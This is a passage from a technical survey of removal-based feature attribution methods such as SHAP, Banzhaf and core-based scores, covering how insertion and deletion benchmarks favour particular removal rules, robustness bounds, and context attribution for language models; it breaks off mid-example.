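As a compromise, *RelShap* (2026) fills in missing values using known rules that determine one feature from another, and draws the rest from their marginal distribution. For example, if the postcode is available, the method fills in the city it determines. In a linear model where *x*₁ determines *x*₂, the method moves *β*(*x*₂ − E[*X*₂])/2 from the marginal score of *x*₂ to that of *x*₁, where *β* is the weight of *x*₂. With a weight of 2, a value of 4 and a mean of 2.5, the shift is 1.5.

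The compromise avoids only some impossible inputs. If the city is available but the postcode is missing, RelShap draws the postcode from the whole dataset, so it can still pair the city with a postcode from elsewhere. Conditional removal would use only postcodes from that city.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes newer methods that replace the conditional average with an oblique projection. The conditional average is an orthogonal projection, meaning that it is the function of the kept features closest to the model in squared error. An oblique projection maps the model onto the same set of functions from a different angle and takes the dependence between features into account. These methods aim to keep one feature's effect out of another feature's score.

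The paper's example, *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂ with normally distributed features, shows why this might help. Suppose the features each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (0, 1). We calculate a conditional Shapley value of −1.2 for *x*₁, although *x*₁ is at its mean. The marginal value is −0.4, so marginal removal reduces the effect of the correlation here but doesn't eliminate it.

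Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start from neither probability nor causation. They first define scores for very simple models that return 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, and then build other models from many such rectangles. With their basic definition and two features between 0 and 1, the first feature's score is

$$\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy,$$

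which is uniform removal of the second feature. The result depends on how they score the rectangles, and other definitions lead to other existing methods. Their basic definition also gives an unused feature a nonzero score. For *f* = *x*₁, the second feature always scores 0.5, the average of the model over *x*₁, because the formula doesn't subtract the average prediction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept such results because they deliberately drop the requirement that unused features score zero, which they consider too restrictive.

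Some criticisms of SHAP apply to both marginal and conditional removal. Létoffé and colleagues still object that SHAP can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. The two features in their earlier example were independent, so both kinds of removal give the same misleading scores.

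## Experiments with new combinations, and why the tests are not neutral

Any removal rule can be combined with any summary, but before 2021 researchers had tried only some combinations. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues implemented 80 methods, 68 of which were new.

| Dataset | Model | Behavior | Removal rules | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Ensemble of decision trees | Prediction | 6 | 30 |
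| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14-layer neural network | Loss on one example | 5 | 25 |
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | Loss over the dataset | 5 | 25 |

All three experiments used default values (a baseline), uniform removal, the product of marginals, marginal removal and a surrogate model, which approximates conditional removal. The census experiment also used a separate model for each subset of features. The experiments combined each removal rule with five summaries: remove one, include one, mean when included, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value.

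The experiments track only one model behavior per dataset, so they compare removal rules and summaries but not behaviors. They also leave out methods that select a subset of features.

### Census income

The census model uses 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. These have only 4,096 subsets, so Covert and colleagues could train a separate model for each. They did not know the true conditional distributions, so they used the separate models as a reference. They explained the predictions for 256 people and measured how close each removal rule's scores came to the reference scores computed with the same summary.

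The surrogate came closest to the reference on average, measured by both correlation and squared error, but it occasionally made large errors. Default values and uniform removal usually gave very different scores from the reference. Marginal removal and the product of marginals sometimes did as well as the surrogate. These two methods gave nearly identical explanations, which suggests that the features depend on each other only weakly or that the model doesn't use the dependence.

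The reference favors conditional removal because well-trained separate models also approximate it. The comparison therefore shows that a surrogate approximates conditional removal well, but not that conditional removal gives the best explanations.

Among the summaries, the mean when included differed most from the others, partly because of scale. Covert and colleagues compared the census explanations by Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to scale. In the hospital's alarm example, the distance between this summary's scores and the Banzhaf values is 1.57, even though both rank the features in the same order. When Covert and colleagues used correlation instead, on the breast cancer data, the two summaries gave similar results.

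### How insertion and deletion tests work

Nobody knows the correct scores for a complicated model, so researchers often test an explanation by removing the features it ranks highest. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Remove the top feature, run the model and record the result.
3. Remove the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
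4. Plot the results and measure the area under the curve.

If the test records the probability of the predicted class, a smaller area is better, because removing the important features first should make the probability fall quickly. If it records the loss, a larger area is better.

The insertion test starts with every feature missing and restores the top-ranked ones first. A good ranking should make the probability rise quickly or the loss fall quickly.

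Both tests come from the paper that introduced RISE. The deletion test is also known as pixel flipping, and *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines it as replacing the top-ranked pixels with "a placeholder value". The tester therefore has to choose a removal rule, just as the designer of an explanation method does.

To see why this matters, suppose a model takes two pixels and returns the probability that an image shows a four. One pixel is part of the stem, and the other is at the top, where ink would turn the four into a nine. Each pixel is inked half the time, independently of the other.

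| | Top blank | Top inked |
|---|---|---|
| Stem blank | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stem inked | 0.9 | 0.1 |

We want to explain an image with an inked stem and a blank top, for which the prediction is 0.9. If removal sets a pixel to blank, the top is already absent, so the Shapley values are 0.6 for the stem and 0 for the top. If removal averages over the pixel's possible values, they are 0.225 and 0.325. The top now ranks first because knowing that it is blank rules out a nine. (Marginal and conditional removal agree here because the pixels are independent.)

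The table shows the results of the deletion test for both rankings. Each score is the average of the probabilities recorded with no pixels, one pixel and both pixels removed, and a lower score is better.

| How the test removes pixels | Stem removed first | Top removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Set them to blank | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average over their values | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Each explanation beats the others when the test removes pixels the same way it does. With two features and a test that tracks the prediction, this always happens, because the difference between the two Shapley values is *u*({1}) − *u*({2}), and its sign also determines which feature the test should remove first. With more features, the explanation is no longer guaranteed to beat the others, but it can still have an advantage.

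### The reversal on handwritten digits

Covert and colleagues demonstrated this advantage on 100 MNIST digits. They kept the explanations the same and changed only how the test removed pixels. The tests recorded the model's loss, so higher deletion scores and lower insertion scores are better. These are the results for the Shapley value with two removal rules:

| How the test removes pixels | Deletion: default values | Deletion: surrogate | Insertion: default values | Insertion: surrogate |
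|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set them to zero | 10.286 | 4.443 | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| Use the surrogate | 0.466 | 3.151 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Use a new model trained with missing inputs | 0.690 | 3.728 | 0.054 | 0.015 |

When the test sets pixels to zero, the explanation based on default values has more than twice the deletion score of the one based on the surrogate. When the test uses the surrogate, the surrogate-based explanation has almost seven times the deletion score of the other. The ranking by insertion score also reverses. A paper that reported only one of these tests could therefore present either method as clearly better, depending on which test it chose.

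An explanation can still narrowly lose a test that uses its own removal rule. When the insertion test used zeros for removed features, Shapley values with marginal removal scored 0.125, better than the 0.134 for Shapley values with default values.

The third test is not much more neutral than the second, even though none of the 25 explanation methods removes features with the new model. The new model is trained with randomly missing inputs, so it learns to predict the label from whatever inputs are available. If it trains well, its predictions match conditional removal applied to an ideal classifier. The surrogate approximates conditional removal applied to the original classifier, so the new model and the surrogate should make similar predictions when the original classifier is good. This explains why the third test gives nearly the same results as the second.

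The third test also measures how much the features reveal about the label, even if the original model doesn't use them. In the earlier example, a poor model returns *x*₁ when the label always equals *x*₂. The new model would learn to use *x*₂, so an explanation that ranks *x*₂ first would score better.

Covert and colleagues raise similar concerns about two other tests. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, checks whether the scores of a group of features add up to the change in the output from setting those features to zero. It therefore favors methods that also use zeros, such as occlusion, RISE and CXPlain. ROAR trains a new model without the top-ranked features and measures how much accuracy falls, which favors methods that account for retraining.

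The tests can favor a particular summary, not just a particular removal rule. Insertion and deletion add or remove features one at a time, so they evaluate the model on subsets of every size, and the Shapley value gives every size the same total weight. Covert and colleagues think this explains why the Shapley value did so well.

### How removal and summary interact

The MNIST results also show that the best removal rule can depend on the summary. These are deletion scores from the test that uses the new model:

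| Removal rule | Remove one | Include one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default values | 0.449 | 0.757 | 0.690 |
| Marginal | 1.054 | 0.181 | 1.781 |
| Surrogate | 0.300 | 1.189 | 3.728 |

The surrogate scores about twice as high as marginal removal when the summary is the Shapley value, but less than a third as high when the summary is remove-one. We can combine any removal rule with any summary, but we can't judge a removal rule without knowing which summary it will be used with.

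Covert and colleagues saw the problem in the explanation for a single digit, a four. When they used the surrogate and removed one pixel at a time, the result was mostly noise. The surrogate can infer a missing pixel from its neighbors, so removing one hardly affects the loss, and small errors in the surrogate can be larger than that effect.

The model *f* = *x*₁ shows how this happens. Suppose the two features agree 99% of the time and the input is (1, 1). Under conditional removal, hiding *x*₁ lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.99, so its remove-one score is 0.01. If the surrogate's prediction from *x*₂ alone is wrong by 0.02 in either direction, the score could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.03, so even its sign is unreliable. The Shapley value of *x*₁ is 0.255 because it also counts the effect of adding *x*₁ first, and the same error would change it by only 0.01.

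This matters because remove-one is much more common than include-one among existing methods. With the surrogate, the Shapley explanation of the four looked most like the include-one explanation. It highlighted regions at the top and bottom that distinguish a four from an eight or a nine, and indicated that an unusual curve on the left may have made the prediction worse.

Default values caused a different problem in MNIST, where background pixels are already zero, so replacing one with zero changes nothing. Scores based on marginal contributions then give every blank pixel zero, including those in the gap that distinguishes a four from a nine. Switching from remove-one to the Shapley value can't fix this, because adding a blank pixel to any subset leaves the subset's value unchanged.

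In other cases, a different summary can offset a problem caused by the removal rule. When *x*₁ has nine exact copies, Shapley values with conditional removal divide the credit equally among all ten features. Asymmetric Shapley values that always put *x*₁ first give it all the credit, but the user has to know that *x*₁ should come first, because the predictions under conditional removal are the same for all ten.

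A selection rule with a small penalty for each feature would also give a short explanation, since any one of the ten features is enough to predict the output. But it could just as easily select a copy of *x*₁ as *x*₁ itself.

### Breast cancer genes

The breast cancer data contained the activity of 17,814 genes in 510 patients, whose tumors belonged to several molecular subtypes. Covert and colleagues analyzed only 100 genes to limit overfitting. They drew ten random sets of 100 genes and kept the one that predicted the subtypes best. They then ranked its genes by their effect on the model's loss over the dataset.

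Each ranking was scored by the average loss of 20 new models, trained on the top gene, the top two genes, and so on up to the top 20. The surrogate with the Shapley value did best overall. This combination is close to SAGE. The mean when included did about as well. Include-one did poorly, possibly because it ignores interactions between genes. Uniform removal did poorly with every summary.

A method also scores well on this test by finding genes that are informative about the label, even if it is not faithful to the original model. The test therefore suits a search for genes to study but not an audit of the logistic regression model.

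Most of the methods ranked the gene ESR1 first. Researchers had already linked ESR1 to breast cancer, along with CCNB2 and TXNL4B, which ranked highly under the surrogate with the Shapley value. But Covert and colleagues did not grade the methods by how many known cancer genes they found, because the literature often leaves it unclear whether a gene is associated with the disease.

The choice of summary sometimes mattered more than the choice of removal rule. Shapley explanations with different removal rules correlated more strongly with each other than with explanations that shared their removal rule but used a different summary.

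### Combining the two ends of the ranking

Researchers have since tried to make the tests depend less on how they remove features. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, created 40 versions of the deletion test. They combined two image classifiers, four numbers of image patches and five ways to fill a missing patch:

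- the average color of the dataset
- the same patch from another training image
- a color from elsewhere in the image
- colors extended from the surrounding pixels
- content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator

Blücher and colleagues used the tests to rank several gradient-based methods and a random ranking on 100 photographs. The 40 tests produced 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most important patches first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients came first in two tests and last in two others. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone could support almost any method by choosing the right test.

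They traced part of the problem to how quickly the prediction falls when patches are removed in a random order. Let *R* be the area under the prediction curve for random removal, where an area of 1 means that the probability stays at 1 throughout. Removing the most important patches first can lower the area by at most *R*, while removing the least important ones first can raise it by at most 1 − *R*. If *R* is 0.1, for instance, the first test leaves little room to distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

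They therefore subtract one area from the other, a measure they call the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least important first}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most important first}}.$$

Here AUC is the area under the curve. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and the maximum is 1 whatever the value of *R*.

With SRG, the 40 tests produced only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighboring methods near the bottom. The scores also became more stable. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across the tests was 0.0110 or 0.0128, depending on the one-sided measure, and 0.0005 with SRG.

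Subtracting the areas cancels the effect of a random order, but it doesn't settle which pixel is more important in the two-pixel example. Ranking the stem first gives an SRG of 0.20 if the test sets pixels to blank and −0.03 if it averages over their values.

Blücher and colleagues also measured the advantage of using the same removal rule for the explanation and the test. They computed Shapley values with four of the fillings and compared them in four tests, each using one of the same fillings. The explanation whose filling matched the test had the highest SRG in three tests and was 0.0015 below the highest in the fourth.

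In the test that extended colors from surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same removal method scored 0.47. Shapley values based on the average color scored 0.40, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35 and PredDiff scored 0.33. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that the Shapley value stayed ahead of the other methods even with the worst mismatch. But the mismatch lowered the Shapley score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 gap between the mismatched Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation, so a mismatch could still change which of two similar methods scores higher.

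### Back to the baseline

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of fillings and reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Back to the Baseline*, a manuscript dated June 2024 that appeared online in December 2025. They evaluated 14,000 explanations of an image classifier using 11 baselines, including noise, constant colors, shuffled pixels and images that kept only some of the original frequencies. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the baseline. SRG's rankings also depended on the baseline when they tried it with ten baselines and 12 attribution methods. They think Blücher and colleagues got more stable results because they used fillings that removed less information.

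Picard and colleagues also show that the dependence occurs even in a linear model. Setting feature *i* to zero lowers the output by its weight times its value, *wᵢxᵢ*, so the best ranking for the deletion test puts the features with the largest *wᵢxᵢ* first, as occlusion and RISE do. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by *wᵢ*/2 on average, so the best ranking depends only on the weights.

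They conclude that ranking features by their gradients, which are the weights, is best under this noise. Their proof has the order backwards, because adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. For the model 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the input (4, 1), changing *x*₁ first gives average outputs of 9, 10 and 10.5, while changing *x*₂ first gives 9, 9.5 and 10.5. The second sequence is lower, so the smaller weight should come first. If zeros replace the features instead, *x*₁ should come first, so their main claim that the best ranking depends on the baseline, even for a linear model, still holds.

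The insertion test gave more stable rankings than deletion because it starts with an image made entirely of filling, which is often unlike anything the classifier saw in training. To measure this, Picard and colleagues compared the classifier's internal representation of each altered image with that of the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those in training. Explanations may therefore score well for quickly making the image look normal again, rather than for finding what drove the original prediction.

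*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had made a similar point about deletion. A prediction may fall because the test removed useful information, or because the altered image is unlike those the model was trained on.

Picard and colleagues propose that a baseline should remove as much information as possible while keeping the image close to the training data. None of the existing baselines they tested did both well, so they used an optimizer to create an image that reduces the activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer to zero. The classifier's output for this image depends only on constants in its final layer. Different classifiers need different images, because an image that looks blank to a person can still push a neural network toward a particular class.

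This baseline balanced the two goals better than the others did, though the optimizer may not find the best possible image. But Picard and colleagues chose the two goals themselves, and a better balance doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

### Should the filling preserve the prediction?

The two papers disagree most clearly about fillings from an image generator. Blücher and colleagues consider a filling reliable if the classifier still recognizes the original class after random patches are removed. The diffusion model did best by this standard. Picard and colleagues see the same outcome as a failure to remove information.

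Their example is a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, a generator will use the rest of the photograph to fill the gap with more snow. The prediction won't change, so the snow will wrongly appear unimportant. Filling the gap with gray would remove the snow but make the photograph unnatural.

This repeats the disagreement about conditional removal. A generator fills in what the rest of the image implies, so the test measures what a feature adds to the others. A filling that ignores the rest of the image better tests whether the classifier uses the snow, but it makes the classifier respond to images unlike those it trained on.

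Researchers still use both approaches. For example, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to fill in parts of the image, so the husky example applies to it too.

Another option is to standardize the tests. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, introduces Meta-Rank, a platform that compares eight attribution methods on six kinds of model and four datasets. Shared settings make papers easier to compare, but they can't make a removal rule neutral.

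*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds, so the researchers can produce a new image without a beak or a wing instead of having to fill in the removed part. This works because they control how the images are made, which isn't possible with ordinary photographs or patient records.

### How much the scores can change

Even without knowing the correct scores, we can ask how much an explanation changes when the input or the model changes slightly. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove upper bounds on this change for baseline, marginal and conditional removal. If the input changes by Δ*x* and the scores change by Δ*φ* as a result, the bound is

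$$\|\Delta\phi\|_2 \le g\,h\,\|\Delta x\|_2.$$

Here *φ* is the list of scores for all *d* features, and the double bars measure Euclidean length. The factor *g* depends on the removal rule and *h* on the summary:

| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal removal | *g* = *L* |
| Conditional removal | *g* = *L* + 2*BM* |
| Shapley value, Banzhaf value or remove one | *h* = 2√*d* |
| Mean when included | *h* = √*d* |

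*L* is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change with its input, and *B* is the largest size of that output. *M* measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features can change as the kept features change.

The factor *M* appears because conditional removal uses the kept features twice, as inputs to the model and as evidence about the removed features. If the features are independent, *M* is 0 and all three removal rules have the same bound. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an *M* of about 1.05. If the model returns a probability, this adds 2.1 to *L*. At a correlation of 0.99, it adds about 10.

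The summary factors are easy to derive. Suppose no subset's prediction changes by more than *ε*. A Shapley value averages differences between two predictions, so it can't change by more than 2*ε*, and a vector of *d* Shapley values can't move by more than 2*ε*√*d* in Euclidean distance. The mean when included averages single predictions, so its bound is half as large.

A second bound favors the Banzhaf value, because this bound uses the combined size of the changes in all the predictions rather than the largest change. If each prediction changes by at most *ε*, the bound implies that the Banzhaf scores change by at most 2*ε* in total, however many features there are. The first bound would allow 8.9*ε* with 20 features. The Shapley value has the best version of the second bound among summaries whose scores must add up to the total and stay within the range of each feature's marginal contributions.

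Conditional removal has an advantage when the model changes instead of the input:

$$\|\Delta\phi\|_2 \le h\,\|f-f'\|_\infty.$$

The last term is the largest difference between the outputs of the original model *f* and the changed model *f′*. Under baseline or marginal removal, this maximum is taken over every possible input, but under conditional removal, only over inputs that can occur in the data.

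For example, if two features are always equal, replacing the model *x*₁ with *x*₂ leaves the conditional scores unchanged but moves the marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) by a distance of 0.71. The bound for marginal removal is 2.83, because the models differ by 1 on the impossible inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0).

This difference matters if a developer wants to deceive an auditor. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers modified models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. Such a model can behave normally on real cases and differently on the unrealistic inputs that the explanation method creates. Conditional removal makes this deception harder because it avoids those inputs.

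In an experiment with synthetic data, Lin and colleagues confirmed that conditional removal was more robust to changes in the model that mostly affected unrealistic inputs. They also trained neural networks with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small and so encourages a smaller *L*. On wine quality data, stronger weight decay made the Shapley values more stable under small changes to the input, with all three removal rules. The bounds were often much larger than the observed changes because they allow for the worst case anywhere in the model.

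## Which combinations remain untried, and which are worth trying

The framework has 14 removal rules, six behaviors and eight summaries, so it allows 14 × 6 × 8 = 672 methods. Covert and colleagues drew the removal rules and summaries as a grid. Most of the grid's empty positions are less promising than they look, although the researchers described them as opportunities to develop new methods.

### Counting the combinations

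Covert and colleagues don't give totals, so these figures are our own count from their list of methods:

| | Pairs of removal rule and summary | All three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 112 | 672 |
| Used by the 26 methods | 21 | 27 |
| Added by the 2021 experiments | 17 | 59 |
| Still empty | 74 | 586 |

The 26 methods use 27 combinations because some have two versions, such as SHAP with conditional or marginal removal, while others share all three choices with another method.

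The experiments covered 80 methods, but 16 of these used the Banzhaf value, which is not one of the eight summaries. Five others match a method in the catalog exactly, which leaves 59. (The 68 methods that Covert and colleagues called new include those with Banzhaf values. They seem to have left out near matches, such as a surrogate with Shapley values, which closely resembles SHAP.)

### Why few of the gaps are opportunities

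Many untried combinations duplicate ones already tried. Zeros are one kind of default value, and generated content, surrogates, training with missing features and separate models can all approximate conditional removal. Blurring and LIME's rule for tabular data can be dropped because they aren't subset functions. Merging the duplicates then leaves seven removal rules, and so 56 pairs instead of 112. The catalog and the experiments cover 25 of those 56.

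That leaves 31 pairs:

- Fourteen use extended pixels or averaging inside a tree, which work only for images and for decision trees.
- Four use LIME's additive model, which can reproduce the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and both single-feature scores if we choose the right weights.
- Thirteen select a subset of features.

The real gap is therefore in feature selection. The count of untried combinations there is slightly too high, because the original Meaningful Perturbations paper proposed filling removed features with a constant value as well as blurring them.

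Two model behaviors can also give the same result. Suppose a method selects the five features that give the correct class the highest probability *p*. Selecting the five that give the lowest cross-entropy loss would pick the same features, because the loss is −ln *p*, which falls whenever *p* rises.

Some combinations are possible but uninformative. For example, we could fill in removed pixels by extending the remaining ones, and score each pixel by adding it alone to an empty image. That pixel's color would then fill the whole image, so the score would measure how the classifier responds to a solid color, which is rarely useful for explaining how it classifies a photograph.

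Other combinations take too much computation. Suppose we divide a photograph into 100 patches and look for the best five, training a separate network for each candidate set. There are 75,287,520 sets, so at one hour per network the search would take about 8,600 years. Adding the best patch at each step would require only 490 networks, but could miss the best set.

Whether a new combination gives new scores also depends on the model and the data. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use a smaller grid with three removal rules, three behaviors and three summaries. Instead of adding combinations, they look for regions of the data where the existing ones agree. Their example is the model

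$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where *x*₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and *x*₁ averages zero. With marginal removal, adding *x*₁ first has no effect on the average prediction, while removing it last changes the prediction by 3*x*₁*x*₂. If we look only at cases where *x*₂ = 1, both scores are 3*x*₁.

The removal rules can also agree within a region. In the same model, *x*₄ depends on *x*₃, so conditional removal gives *x*₄ some credit for its information about *x*₃. This credit disappears if *x*₃ is constant within the region. A fair test of a new combination should therefore use data with strong interactions or dependence, since otherwise it may only reproduce the scores of existing methods.

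### Banzhaf values for decision trees

The 2021 experiments combined the Banzhaf value with six removal rules, but not with averaging inside a tree. Karczmarz and colleagues added that combination in 2022. Gevaert and Saeys classify the 2022 method as explaining a single prediction with TreeSHAP's removal rule, so it differs from TreeSHAP only in its summary.

The Banzhaf value is well suited to trees. It gives every subset the same weight, which is the same as keeping each feature with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The average over all subsets then becomes a product along each path through the tree. If no path uses a feature twice, the score is

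$$\psi_i = \sum_{\text{leaves}} v\,(b_i - r_i)\prod_{j \ne i}\frac{b_j + r_j}{2}.$$

The sum is over the leaves whose path tests feature *i*, and the product is over the other features on the path. *v* is the leaf's prediction, *bⱼ* is 1 if the input takes the branch toward that leaf and 0 otherwise, and *rⱼ* is the share of the data at the split that takes this branch.

For example, suppose a tree checks the hospital's three blood tests in order and raises the alarm at the first positive result. Each test is positive half the time, independently of the others, and all three are positive for this patient. The three leaves that raise the alarm contribute 1/2, −3/8 and −3/32 to the first test's score, for a total of 1/32. The first test's Shapley value is 1/24. The Shapley value weights subsets of different sizes differently, so calculating it also requires tracking how many features are present.

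The simpler calculation is a good reason to use this combination if only the ranking matters. But the scores don't add up to the total, and like TreeSHAP's, they can change if the same predictions come from a different tree.

### Summaries from the core

Game theorists also define scores using a group's excess, which is the group's value by itself minus its members' payments. The core contains every division of the total in which no group has a positive excess. If no such division exists, the least core contains the divisions that minimize the largest excess. The nucleolus is a single division that minimizes the largest excess, then the next largest, and so on.

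The hospital's alarm shows what the core adds:

| | Any one test is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each test | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nucleolus score of each test | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Scores allowed by the core | None | 0 to 1 |
| Smallest possible largest excess | 2/3 | 0 |

The core distinguishes between two alarm models that have the same Shapley values. If any one of the three tests is enough to raise the alarm, each test would have to get full credit, so no division of the credit is stable. If all three are needed, no smaller group can raise the alarm, so any division is stable.

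Yan and Procaccia had already proposed core-based explanations in 2021, and *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) argued for the least core as an alternative to the Shapley value. It cites behavioral studies in which the core predicted more accurately than the Shapley value how people divide payments. These studies only weakly support using the core to explain a model, because features don't bargain over payments as people do.

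*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) replaces missing features with their means and tracks the variance of the predictions over a dataset. Under conditional removal, this variance equals a constant minus the squared error, but that isn't true when features are replaced with a baseline such as the mean, so the model behavior is new. The summary is also new. It gives each feature a stability band, which is the range of scores that the core allows, or that the least core allows if the core is empty.

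Suppose *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Each feature alone produces a variance of 1, and together they produce 3.6. In the core, *x*₁ can receive anything from 1 to 2.6, or 28% to 72% of the total. Its Shapley value is 1.8, the middle of that range. If the correlation is −0.8, each feature alone still produces 1, but together they produce only 0.4, so the core is empty.

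Delbianco and Tohmé prove that the nucleolus equals the Shapley value for any linear model. The game for such a model has only individual effects and effects shared by pairs, so at the Shapley value, every group of features has the same excess as the group of all the other features. Moving credit from one group to the other raises the first group's excess by as much as it lowers the second's. The nucleolus can differ from the Shapley value only if three or more features interact.

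Delbianco and Tohmé applied the method to a linear model of the prices of 807 mobile phones. Allocations in the core gave customer ratings between 30% and 63% of the variance and the main camera between 4.5% and 8.9%. Averaging absolute SHAP values gave the camera 12.6%, which is above that range. Delbianco and Tohmé conclude that the usual SHAP explanation is not stable. However, an average of absolute effects doesn't measure a share of the variance, even after rescaling. The result therefore shows that one can't substitute for the other, but not that SHAP values fail to measure what they are meant to measure.

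A second model predicted the size of retail orders from 15 features. Its core was empty, and every possible division gave some group of features less than the group's value, by at least 61% of the total variance. The nucleolus gave the profit margin a share of −0.197, while its Shapley value was −0.011. Price, cost and margin determine each other, so any two of them provide the same information as all three.

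Delbianco and Tohmé also ran a deletion test, in which higher scores were better. The nucleolus scored 0.412, TreeSHAP 0.390 and the Shapley value of the same game 0.380. The test replaced features with the same means as the game did, which gave the nucleolus and the Shapley value the same advantage, so it can't explain the difference between them. However, the result comes from only one model, which they acknowledge couldn't predict new orders at all.

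Calculating the nucleolus exactly is practical for up to about 20 features. An approximation that needs less computation can fit the game closely overall but still give inaccurate scores. With only individual and pairwise effects, it explained about 90% of the variation in the game's values but missed some nucleolus scores by up to 0.18. Including effects shared by three features reduced the largest error to 0.02.

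### Features that help until the picture is complete

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, apply the least core to image classifiers. They replace missing patches with a fixed baseline and track the logit, the classifier's raw output for one class. They study what they call contextual distractors, which are features that lower the logit when added to the rest of the image, even if they raise it when little else is visible.

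Suppose a picture contains the two halves of a cat and a red marker. The marker raises the cat logit by 2 when nothing else is visible and by 1.5 when half of the cat is visible, but lowers it by 1 when the whole cat is visible. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, 0.83. If each half of the cat alone produces a logit of 2 and the whole cat produces 6, the marker's least-core score is 0.5.

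The least core gives the marker less credit because the whole cat scores higher without it. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that a distractor's least-core score can't exceed its remove-one score by more than the largest excess in the least core. In the example, the marker's remove-one score is −1 and the largest excess is 1.5, so its least-core score is at most 0.5.

They tested this on a classifier of dogs, cats and birds. They added a red marker to every dog picture and 30% of the cat pictures, so the classifier learned to associate it with dogs. For most of the 100 cat pictures they examined, the marker's Shapley score was higher than its least-core score. In a natural photograph of a stove, adding the fire to part of the surrounding scene lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley score was 3.60 and its least-core score was 0.85.

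The natural images don't show how common the problem is, because Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. The least core also gave the fire a positive score. Removing the region from the complete image would directly test whether it is a distractor and take only two runs of the model. Nagarajan and colleagues reply that such a score leaves out the feature's help in smaller contexts. Reporting both numbers might be clearer than combining them into one.

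Computing the least core for images also requires sampling. An image split into 64 patches has too many subsets to check, so Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 of them. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) examines how such sampling affects the explanation. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, sampling can make harmful features harder to identify, which is a serious problem for a method meant to find them.

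The least core can also contain infinitely many divisions, so a method needs a rule for choosing one. The egalitarian least core chooses the division with the smallest sum of squared scores. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) shows that ranking features by these scores approximately maximizes the area under the insertion curve. A good result on an insertion test would therefore be weak evidence for the egalitarian least core.

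### Attributing a language model's answer to its context

Removing features is simpler with language models. The input often includes context, such as several web pages, along with the user's question. The model accepts text of varying length, so a method can delete a page without replacing it.

Deletion satisfies both conditions for a subset extension, but it is still a convention. If the model learned a fact during training, it may give the same answer without the page. Deleting one sentence can also change the meaning of the next, for example if the next one begins with "She".

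ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, usually treats each sentence of the context as a feature. It makes these three choices:

- **Feature removal:** it deletes random sets of sentences, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
- **Model behavior:** it tracks the log-odds of the original answer, without generating a new one.
- **Summary:** it fits an additive model with a penalty that sets many of the scores to zero.

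The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Suppose an answer has three words, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so the answer's probability is 0.648. If deleting a sentence reduces the second word's probability to 0.1, the answer's probability falls to 0.081, and its log-odds fall by 3.04.

ContextCite gives every subset the same weight, so without the penalty, and with enough samples, its scores would be Banzhaf values. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* accordingly cites ContextCite for using the Banzhaf value in context attribution.

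MExGen, also from 2024, adapts LIME, SHAP and the remove-one score to generated text. It scores large units of text first and then divides only the most important ones into smaller units, so it needs fewer runs of the model. It can track the probability of the original answer. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, MExGen can instead generate a new answer and measure how similar it is to the original.

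These behaviors don't consider whether the answer is correct. Suppose one web page gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, and the model repeats it. Without that page, the model gives the correct year:

| How the answer becomes a number | With the page | Without the page | Remove-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
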